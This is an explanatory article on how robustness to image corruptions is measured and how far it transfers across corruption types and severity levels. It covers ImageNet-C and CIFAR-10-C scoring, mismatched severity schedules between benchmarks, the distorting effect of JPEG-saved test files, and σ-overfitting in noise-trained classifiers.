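# How Well Robustness to Image Corruptions Carries Over to Other Corruptions and Severity Levels

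## What are image corruptions, and how is robustness to them scored?

An image corruption is a change to an image that leaves its content recognisable. For example, dim light adds noise, camera movement causes blur, and file compression leaves blocky artefacts. People read such images without much trouble, but computer vision models, which learn from labelled examples to name or locate objects, do far worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, and found that it mislabelled 23.9% of clean (uncorrupted) images. Their published scores imply an error rate of about 61% on corrupted copies of the same images.

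Developers can narrow that gap by training a model on corrupted images. But a camera in use will produce corruptions that the training images lacked, or the same ones at a different strength. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) interpret earlier experiments as evidence that networks memorise the specific corruptions in their training images and fail to generalise to new ones. The benefit of this training can carry over partially, and measuring how much requires some terminology.

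Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of images. Each time an image comes up in training, the program alters it but keeps its label, so a dog flipped left to right is still labeled a dog. Flipping and cropping are routine. AugMix is more elaborate. It sends an image through three random chains of operations such as rotation, blends the three results, and blends that mixture with the original. Adding noise to the training images is also data augmentation. Corruptions that a developer applies to the training images are called seen corruptions, and all others are called unseen.

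Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier $f$ still gives an image $x$ the right label $y$ after a corruption $c$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions: $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$. Adversarial robustness is the worst case, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where an attacker picks the small change $\delta$, within a budget $b$, that most damages the particular classifier. Corruptions such as fog aren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, so an average is the natural measure, but its value depends on which corruptions are in $C$ and how they are weighted.

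### Operators, parameters and severity levels

Testing robustness to a corruption such as blur requires a specific algorithm for producing it, called the corruption's operator. The Gaussian noise operator rescales every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clips the result to the same range. Here σ is the parameter, the number that sets the operator's strength. The Gaussian blur operator is not random. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those farther away. Its parameter is also written σ, but it is a distance in pixels that sets how quickly the weights fall off.

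Benchmarks usually express strength as a severity level from 1 to 5. The list that assigns parameter values to those levels, for one operator, is a severity schedule. YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released, contains these:

| Operator and image size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, images wider than 64 pixels (σ) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
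| Gaussian noise, 32-pixel images (σ) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian blur, images wider than 64 pixels (σ, in pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gaussian blur, 32-pixel images (σ, in pixels) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

At severity level 5, the noise on a large photograph has a standard deviation of 38% of the range from black to white, compared with 10% on a tiny one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes similar mismatches between research communities.

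A severity schedule may do more than increase a single parameter. In YAMLE, the snow operator takes seven parameters. JPEG compression uses a quality setting, which falls from 25 to 7 on large images as severity rises. The "saturate" operator reduces an image's colour at levels 1 and 2 but intensifies it from level 3 on, so the step from level 2 to level 3 changes the kind of damage as well as the amount.

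Two operators can also share a name but differ in code. YAMLE reimplements motion blur to avoid depending on an outside image library, so its "motion blur, level 3" may not match the original pixel for pixel. Researchers usually report a test condition by corruption type and severity level. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), for example, defines a corruption setting as the pair $\tau=(c,\ell)$. A reader needs both the schedule and the code to recover the actual strength from this pair.

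### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and the training rule

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This produced 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3,750,000 images in total (*WISE-ATTA*, 2026). The 15 types fall into four groups, and each group has one extra corruption for choosing settings.

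| Group | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise is a coloured version of the salt-and-pepper specks that bit errors can cause. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich made corruptions vary between images even at the same severity level. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud.

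ImageNet-C's images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG compression. In their notes to the code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the dataset's creators strongly prefer that researchers use these saved files rather than generate the corruptions themselves, so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

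The levels range, in their words, "from negligible to pulverizing". Images at the most severe end may not fit the definition of a corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical.

The benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people easily handle new corruptions, such as an unfamiliar Instagram filter. If a model had trained on the 15 test corruptions, its score would overestimate its robustness to others. An earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers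 who do it anyway to say so clearly. It allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. The validation corruptions let developers choose settings, such as augmentation strength, without using the test set, although each closely resembles some of the test corruptions.

The rule leaves room for interpretation. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations (Cutout covers a random patch of the image) from their pool and used no noise or blur, so that the training and test operators would not overlap. In the same paper, they compared AugMix with Patch Uniform, which adds uniform noise to random regions of an image. The original method used Gaussian noise, which they replaced because it is in the test set. This change satisfies the rule, but a Patch Uniform model still trains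 on noise similar to a test corruption, since uniform and Gaussian noise both add a random number to each pixel and differ only in the distribution of that number.

CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. In the original release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file begins with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C because they include the four validation ones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues scored AugMix on 15. Experiments on small images are quick but may mislead. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

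### From error rates to a single score

Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a model mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}$ for the same figure from a reference model. The corruption error for $c$ is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

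$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c.$$

Lower is better. The usual reference is AlexNet, a network from 2012, whose own mCE is 100% by construction. An invented example for one corruption, with errors in per cent, shows how the arithmetic works:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
| Model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
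| Model B | 10 | 15 | 45 | 85 | 95 | 250 |

In this invented example, both models have a corruption error of 250/395, or 63.3%, but Model A gets worse gradually, while Model B is excellent on faint corruption and no better than the reference at level 5. Model B is therefore the better choice for mild noise and Model A for severe noise, which their equal corruption errors don't show. Published results can also hide such differences, because conventions differ on which levels to report. In test-time adaptation, where a model keeps adjusting to the images it receives in use, *WISE-ATTA* follows what it calls standard practice and reports only severity 5. Under that convention, Model A would come out 25 percentage points ahead.

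Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make hard and easy corruptions comparable, but it also sets their weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error as 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. Because of this division, an mCE is not an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but mislabels only about 61% of the corrupted images.

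Papers do not all report the same quantity. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside the mCE. On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues skip the division and average the raw errors, so their CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C scores are in different units. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses "mCE" for an average error across four test sets, including ImageNet-C. Scores for the same architecture can differ even when the formula is the same. According to the code notes on Ecosyste.ms, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, but Lopes and colleagues, who proposed the patch-noise method, started from a ResNet-50 at 80.6%. This 3.9-point gap is larger than Patch Uniform's 2.4-point improvement over the 76.7% baseline, so comparisons between papers are safe only if the baselines agree.

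A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate in general. To separate this from robustness proper, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute how much a model loses relative to its own clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}})}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions. The inner brackets follow Wang and colleagues. The 2019 paper omits them, but only subtracting the clean error at every severity level reproduces its published figures. Suppose the clean error is 45% for the reference model, 25% for Model A and 8% for Model B. Model A scores (250 − 125)/(395 − 225), or 73.5%, and Model B scores (250 − 40)/170, or 123.5%. Their relative scores differ only because their clean errors differ.

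A real model can do better than AlexNet on one of the two measures and worse on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but had a relative mCE of 105.0%, meaning that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4%) and a relative mCE of 92.8%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet came from better overall accuracy.

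### Four degrees of change

None of these scores measures how similar the test corruptions are to the training ones. For example, if a developer trains a classifier on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12, a test can differ from that training to any of four degrees.

1. The same operator at the same strength: Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12 on new photographs. The random numbers are fresh, but they come from the same distribution.
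2. The same operator at another strength: Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08, say, or at 0.38.
3. Another operator of the same family: shot noise, whose size depends on how bright the pixel is. For a model that trained on motion blur, a second program's version of motion blur belongs here too.
4. An operator unlike any seen: fog, or JPEG compression.

Grouping corruptions into families is partly a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and Dietterich classify brightness as a weather corruption, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a digital change. A model's responses to corruptions may not follow either grouping.

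A single mCE mixes these degrees together. If a developer trains with uniform noise, as the rule permits, ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions resemble the training corruption and most of the other twelve do not. Suppose this training lowers ResNet-50's corruption errors on the three noises from 80, 82 and 83% to 50% each and changes nothing else. The mCE would fall from 76.7% to about 70.4%, which would look like a general gain in robustness even though the model improved only on noise. The notes on Ecosyste.ms recommend checking each method's results on all 15 corruptions, since some methods help on certain corruptions and hurt on others.

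## Does the same severity level mean the same thing across benchmarks?

Severity levels rank the settings of a single corruption, usually from mild to severe, but they do not measure how much the image changes. Level 3 blur and level 3 fog share a number only because each is the middle setting in its own list. The gap between levels 2 and 4 also depends on the corruption and the benchmark, which matters to anyone who trains a model at one level and tests it at the other.

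*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, a May 2026 paper by Stefan Becker and colleagues at the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute, provides the broadest set of measurements. They gathered 59 operators for degrading images: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 that imitate failures in a camera or its electronics, such as a damaged focus motor. They applied each operator at five levels to the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and used three measures to compare the degraded images with the originals.

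Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on pixel differences. Square the difference at each pixel and average the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

in decibels (dB). A lower PSNR means a stronger corruption, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images by brightness, contrast and how well their patterns match. It equals 1 for identical images, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, which grows with the damage. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between a neural network's internal responses to the two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. It also grows with the damage.

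Here are their results for 12 of the ImageNet-C style operators:

| Operator | PSNR, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | LPIPS, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 0.513 |
| Impulse noise | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 0.491 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0.428 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 0.402 |
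| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 0.418 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 0.394 |
| Contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 0.339 |
| Saturate | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 0.083 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 0.286 |
| Pixelation | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 0.227 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.207 |

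At level 3, PSNR ranges from 9.7 dB for frost to 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, which means the squared error for frost is fifty times larger. Even at level 1, frost changes the pixels far more than JPEG compression does at level 5.

Which corruption is stronger also depends on the measure. Frost at level 3 is much stronger than defocus blur by PSNR but slightly weaker by LPIPS. Frost adds a bright texture that changes most pixel values a great deal, whereas blur keeps the overall brightness and removes fine detail.

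### Levels that run backwards

Elastic transformation is stronger at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5, as measured by both PSNR and LPIPS. YAMLE's code suggests that the cause is the operator's first step, which shifts and skews the whole image by a random amount before the second step adds smaller ripples. On large images, the maximum displacement in the first step is 10% of the image's width at level 1, 20% at level 2, and 2% from level 3 on. A shift of even a few pixels misaligns every edge with the original, so PSNR falls sharply, although the picture may still look natural.

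Frost has a smaller reversal, with PSNR rising from 9.7 dB at level 3 to 10.3 dB at level 4. In YAMLE's schedule, both levels add the same amount of frost, but level 4 dims the underlying photograph a little more. The dimming cancels some of the added brightness and brings the pixel values closer to the original. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels in rounds, which drop from two at level 1 to one at level 2, and from three at level 3 to two at level 4. PSNR rises slightly at both steps.

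Such reversals matter for experiments on transfer between levels. If a model trained on level 5 elastic transformation does badly at level 2, it is failing on images with larger displacements than any in its training, not on a milder version of what it saw.

Some camera-failure operators are also poorly ordered by severity. The "sensor broken" operator gives about 19.1 dB at all five levels, so the levels barely differ in severity. The damaged gamma correction operator, which distorts the brightness curve, gives 14.5 dB at level 1, barely changes the image at level 2 (29.8 dB), and then strengthens to 11.5 dB at level 5.

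### The same name in two benchmarks

Gaussian blur appears in both the ImageNet-C family and the image-quality family, and Becker and colleagues measured both versions on the same photographs:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C style, PSNR | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Image-quality version, PSNR | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
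| ImageNet-C style, LPIPS | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Image-quality version, LPIPS | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

The image-quality version leaves the picture essentially unchanged at level 1. Its level 3 is about as strong as level 1 in the ImageNet-C family, and its level 4 about as strong as level 2. A model with the same accuracy on "Gaussian blur, level 3" in both benchmarks would therefore have handled much stronger blur in the ImageNet-C family.

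Motion blur levels are harder to match across benchmarks because two versions can agree on one measure and differ on another. Level 5 of the image-quality version and level 1 of the ImageNet-C version both measure 23.8 dB, but their LPIPS values are 0.302 and 0.197.

Some values in the image-quality table may be unreliable. JPEG compression is listed with a PSNR of 4.9 dB at level 1 and 0.5 dB at level 5. At 0.5 dB, pixels would differ from the original by almost the whole range from black to white, which JPEG compression doesn't do, so the fault probably lies in the code or the measurement. Impulse noise and several other operators are listed at 50 dB at every level, a value that Becker and colleagues use where the image is practically unchanged or the measure has reached its limit. The SSIM figures look inconsistent too. The two Gaussian blurs at level 5 have similar PSNR and LPIPS, but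 their 1 − SSIM values are 0.032 and 0.393, which suggests that the calculation differed between the two families.

### Strength and difficulty

Becker and colleagues tested how these levels affect YOLOv10-m, an object detector that draws a box around each object and names it, by running it on the corrupted COCO images. Its score, mean average precision, combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how closely a box must fit. At the same level, the ImageNet-C style operators generally lowered this score more than the image-quality ones, as one would expect from operators designed as stress tests. The camera failures caused some abrupt collapses that the other two families did not. The team also ran three more detectors (YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR) to check whether the trends held across designs. Elastic transformation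 moves the image but leaves the boxes used for scoring where they were, so some of the measured loss comes from this mismatch.

Becker and colleagues call their measurements "descriptive rather than predictive". PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how far an image has moved from the original, not how hard the task has become. For example, if no pixel leaves the allowed range, adding 0.18 to every pixel of a grey photograph gives the same mean squared error (0.18²) and PSNR (14.9 dB) as adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. The first change brightens the picture and keeps every edge intact, while the second covers it in grain.

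Results for real models show the same split. Averaged over five levels, PSNR is 14.2 dB for brightness and 15.0 dB for impulse noise, so brightness is slightly stronger by this measure. Yet AlexNet's error rate is about 36 percentage points lower under changed brightness than under impulse noise. The PSNR figures come from COCO and the error rates from ImageNet, but the difference in datasets is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Equal PSNR would therefore be a poor basis for calling two corruptions equally difficult.

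### From σ to decibels

For Gaussian noise, one can calculate the measured strength from the parameter. If $n$ is the noise at one pixel, the squared error averages $\mathbb{E}[n^2]=\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\sigma^2=-20\log_{10}\sigma.$$

Doubling σ lowers PSNR by 6 dB. The next table shows the formula's results for the noise schedules used on large images (as in ImageNet-C) and 32-pixel images (as in CIFAR-10-C), along with the values Becker and colleagues measured for the large-image schedule.

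| Level | σ, large images | PSNR by formula | PSNR measured | σ, 32-pixel images | PSNR by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 0.04 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 0.06 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 0.08 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 0.09 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 0.10 | 20.0 |

The measured values are higher than the formula predicts, and the gap grows from 0.4 dB at level 1 to 2.2 dB at level 5. The main reason is clipping, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. A white pixel cannot get any brighter, so the positive half of the noise has no effect on it and its squared error is only σ²/2, which is worth 3 dB. A mid-grey pixel is safe at σ = 0.08, since the noise would have to exceed six standard deviations to push it out of range. At σ = 0.38, about 19% of the random numbers do push it out. The noise that survives clipping at level 5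 is about as strong as unclipped noise with σ = 0.29. (Averaging PSNR image by image, as Becker and colleagues did, also gives a slightly higher figure than pooling all the pixel errors first.)

In the last two rows of the table, the σ of the noise on ImageNet-C's large images is twice that on CIFAR-10-C's 32-pixel images at levels 1 and 2, 2.25 times at level 3, 2.9 times at level 4 and 3.8 times at level 5. The most severe noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. YAMLE has a third schedule for 64-pixel images, so σ = 0.08 can be level 1, 2 or 3 depending on image size.

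The spacing between severity levels also differs. From level 4 to level 5, σ rises by 46% on ImageNet-C's large images but by only 11% on CIFAR-10-C's 32-pixel ones. A model trained at level 4 that keeps its accuracy at level 5 has therefore generalised over a much larger change in ImageNet-C than in CIFAR-10-C.

No single rule converts levels between the two benchmarks, because the other operators do not follow the pattern of Gaussian noise. JPEG quality is 40 at level 5 on 32-pixel images, which is milder than the 25 used at level 1 on large images. For contrast, the code multiplies each pixel's distance from the mean colour by a factor. Level 3 on small images uses the same factor as level 1 on large ones (0.4), but level 5 on small images (0.15) lies between levels 3 and 4 on large ones (0.2 and 0.1).

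Gaussian blur is wider in pixels on large images, but it spans a larger share of the picture's width on small ones. At level 1, it is 1 pixel wide on a 224-pixel image, or 0.4% of the width, and 0.4 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image, or 1.25%. At level 5, the shares are 2.7% and 3.1%. If an object fills the same fraction of both pictures, the blur covers a larger share of it on the small image at every level.

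### Saved files and corruption in memory

Even with the same operator, schedule and image size, saving the images can change the test. Researchers can corrupt each clean image in memory, just before the model receives it, or use ImageNet-C's saved files, where every corrupted image has also been lightly compressed as a JPEG.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that this small addition could undo most of the benefit of training on noise. They trained the image classifier Inception v3 with Gaussian noise, drawing a new σ for each image from between 0 and 0.4, a range that includes all five ImageNet-C levels. On level 5 Gaussian noise, the model was 57% accurate when they corrupted the images in memory but 10% accurate on the released files.

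Their accuracies averaged over the five levels, in per cent, were:

| Corruption | Ordinary model, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary model, saved files | Noise-trained, saved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Fog | 59.9 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |

Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points when images were corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 points on the saved files. It lowered accuracy on fog by about 6 points in memory and almost not at all on the files, mainly because the ordinary model did worse on the files. A researcher could conclude from the in-memory results that noise training helps greatly with noise and harms performance on fog, and from the saved files that it makes little difference to either.

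Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to JPEG artefacts that people can barely see. JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and random noise is almost entirely fine detail. During training, the noise in each pixel was independent of the noise in its neighbours, but after compression it no longer is. Image size may also contribute. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the corrupted images at 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Inception v3 normally takes 299 by 299. If the evaluation enlarged the images to fit, that would have smoothed the noise further. Either way, the model had learned to handle one exact form of noise, and a slight change to that noise removed most of its robustness.

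CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this complication because it comes as uncompressed arrays. To make results reproducible, Becker and colleagues recommend that researchers report the code base, the severity schedule, how they selected the images and how they measured the distortion. Ford and colleagues' findings are a good reason to report the file format too.

### Setting levels by their effect

A benchmark designer can base severity levels on how much a corruption affects the image, instead of choosing five parameter values by hand. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues against fixed parameters because the same setting affects different images differently. For example, the same increase in brightness can make objects in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out a bright photograph.

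Their scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives in the corrupted image. They define the visual change as $\Delta_v=\max(0,1-\text{VIF})$, so 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that no visual information is left. To test a model, they draw parameter values at random, corrupt the images and calculate $\Delta_v$ for each one. They then group images with the same $\Delta_v$, find the model's accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve. The robustness score is the area under that curve from 0 to 1, which gives every degree of visual change equal weight:

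$$\mathcal{R}_a=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(f(x')=y\mid\Delta_v=v)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the corrupted image, $f(x')$ the model's answer and $y$ the right label.

Shen and colleagues checked how much of this range ImageNet-C covers. They divided the range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 images. Coverage was low for the corruptions they compared. Two models with equal ImageNet-C scores could therefore perform differently at strengths that the benchmark hardly tests.

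They also collected results from 7,718 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, and the researchers mapped the models' 1,000 categories onto the same 16. The human results provide a second curve for comparison, though the severity scale itself comes from VIF. If $A^h$ is the area under the human curve and $A^{h>m}$ is the area by which humans lead the model, the model's score relative to humans is $1-A^{h>m}/A^h$. A score of 1 means the model matches or beats average human performance at every degree of change. No model in the study matched people over the whole range, and the gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had indicated. People also coped about equally well with different types of noise, while the models' performance varied with the type, so levels that are equally hard for people may not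 be equally hard for a model.

VIF suits changes to pixel values but not geometric changes such as elastic transformation. The method also uses equal weighting, but Shen and colleagues suggest that a user in the Arctic might want to give heavy snow more weight.

Another option is to tie the levels to the task. Hasan and Peng (2026) do this in *CrowdCC* for crowd counting, where a model estimates the number of people in a picture. Their benchmark has 23 corruptions at three levels: Light, Moderate and High. Where a camera or video encoder has a standard control, such as exposure, they use its settings. For effects that depend on how large people appear, they scale the corruption to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. At the High level, motion blur is a quarter of that distance, or 4.3 pixels in a typical image from one dataset and 8.7 in another. They also adjusted synthetic rain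 and snow until selected features, such as contrast and brightness, fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real bad-weather photographs, and reviewed corrupted images to check that the marked heads were still visible.

Hasan and Peng warn that their severity levels do not imply equal strength or difficulty across corruptions. Across 26 models and four datasets, defocusing the distant part of a scene increased counting error by an average of 18% at the Light level and 182% at High, although the blur was only three times as wide at High. Cast shadows increased the error by an average of 11.5% across all three levels.

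CrowdCC uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Even its High setting is weaker than level 1 in ImageNet-C, yet noise raised the average counting error by 81.5%, and only three other corruptions raised it more. Distant heads in a crowd may be only a few pixels across, so they can be hidden by noise that would hardly obscure a dog filling the frame.

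## Does training at one strength help at another?

Training a model on one strength of a corruption usually helps at nearby strengths too, but the improvement can be uneven. The model may even get worse on images cleaner than the ones it trained on. Most of the evidence comes from Gaussian noise, because its strength depends on a single number, σ.

Some of these tests measure interpolation, where the test strength lies between two training strengths. Others measure extrapolation, where it lies outside the training range. Clean images count as strength zero, so a model trained on clean images and on noise at σ = 0.1 interpolates when tested at σ = 0.05. A model trained only at σ = 0.05 extrapolates when tested at σ = 0.1 or on clean images.

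### σ-overfitting

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a small ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.05 on every training image. They then added noise to 1,000 test images, at strengths from σ = 0 to σ = 0.1, and measured the cross-entropy loss at each strength. This loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right label, so it is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 0.69 when *p* is 50%.

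The loss was lowest at a noise strength σ slightly below 0.05 and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger, although one would expect it to be lowest on clean images and rise steadily with the noise. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting, because the model had adapted to the amount of noise as well as the type.

A higher loss does not always mean more mistakes, since the loss also rises when a model gives the right answer with less confidence. The accuracy figures are less worrying. The noise-trained model was right on 92.5% of clean images, 2.6 percentage points below an ordinary model's 95.1%. On CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, it averaged 87.8%, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary model. Four of the five severity levels there are stronger than the σ = 0.05 used in training, and the strongest is twice as strong, so the benefit of training extended to heavier noise.

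### Why one value of σ leaves gaps

The explanation that Kireev and colleagues offer is geometric. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and adding noise moves that point by a vector $\delta$ with one random number per pixel value. The squared length of this vector is

$$\|\delta\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2.$$

Each term has mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^4$, so the sum has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. The length is the square root of this sum. It is typically close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which grows with the number of pixels, and its standard deviation is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ however many there are.

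A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d$ = 3,072. At σ = 0.05, the noise moves an image by about 2.77, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so nearly all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the clean image. At σ = 0.04, the shell's radius is 2.22, about 16 standard deviations smaller. A person could barely tell the two noise levels apart, but training at σ = 0.05 will almost never include an example as close to the clean image as those at σ = 0.04.

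Kireev and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10-C files and found that Gaussian noise moved images by an average of 2.19 at level 1 and 5.34 at level 5. The formula gives similar distances of 2.22 and 5.54, and clipping slightly shortens the actual ones.

Training with a single σ minimises the average loss over the shell:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|=\sigma\sqrt{d}}\big[\ell(x+\rho)\big].$$

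Here $\ell$ is the loss, $x$ is the clean image and $\rho$ is a random point on the sphere. This average does not depend on the loss inside the sphere, including at its centre, the clean image, so a network can do well on the sphere but badly inside it.

This shows that σ-overfitting is possible, not that it must happen. In the experiments of Ford and colleagues, the boundary between a classifier's right and wrong answers often looked nearly flat close to a clean image. If the boundary is exactly flat and lies at distance $D$, the error rate under noise is

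$$\mu(\sigma)=\Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Under this formula, weaker noise always causes fewer errors. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23, and halving σ then cuts the error rate to about two in a million. Ford and colleagues drew σ from a continuous range in their noise training, whereas Kireev and colleagues used one value, so the two results are compatible. But they do imply that σ-overfitting depends on the shape of the function that the network learns, and that the thin shell is only part of the cause.

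Adversarial training, by comparison, searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the result. Kireev and colleagues limited these changes to a length of 0.1. The search covers every change up to that length, so low loss on the worst one means low loss on all the others. The resulting model showed no σ-overfitting. Mixing in clean images also made little difference, as one would expect if adversarial training already covers smaller changes.

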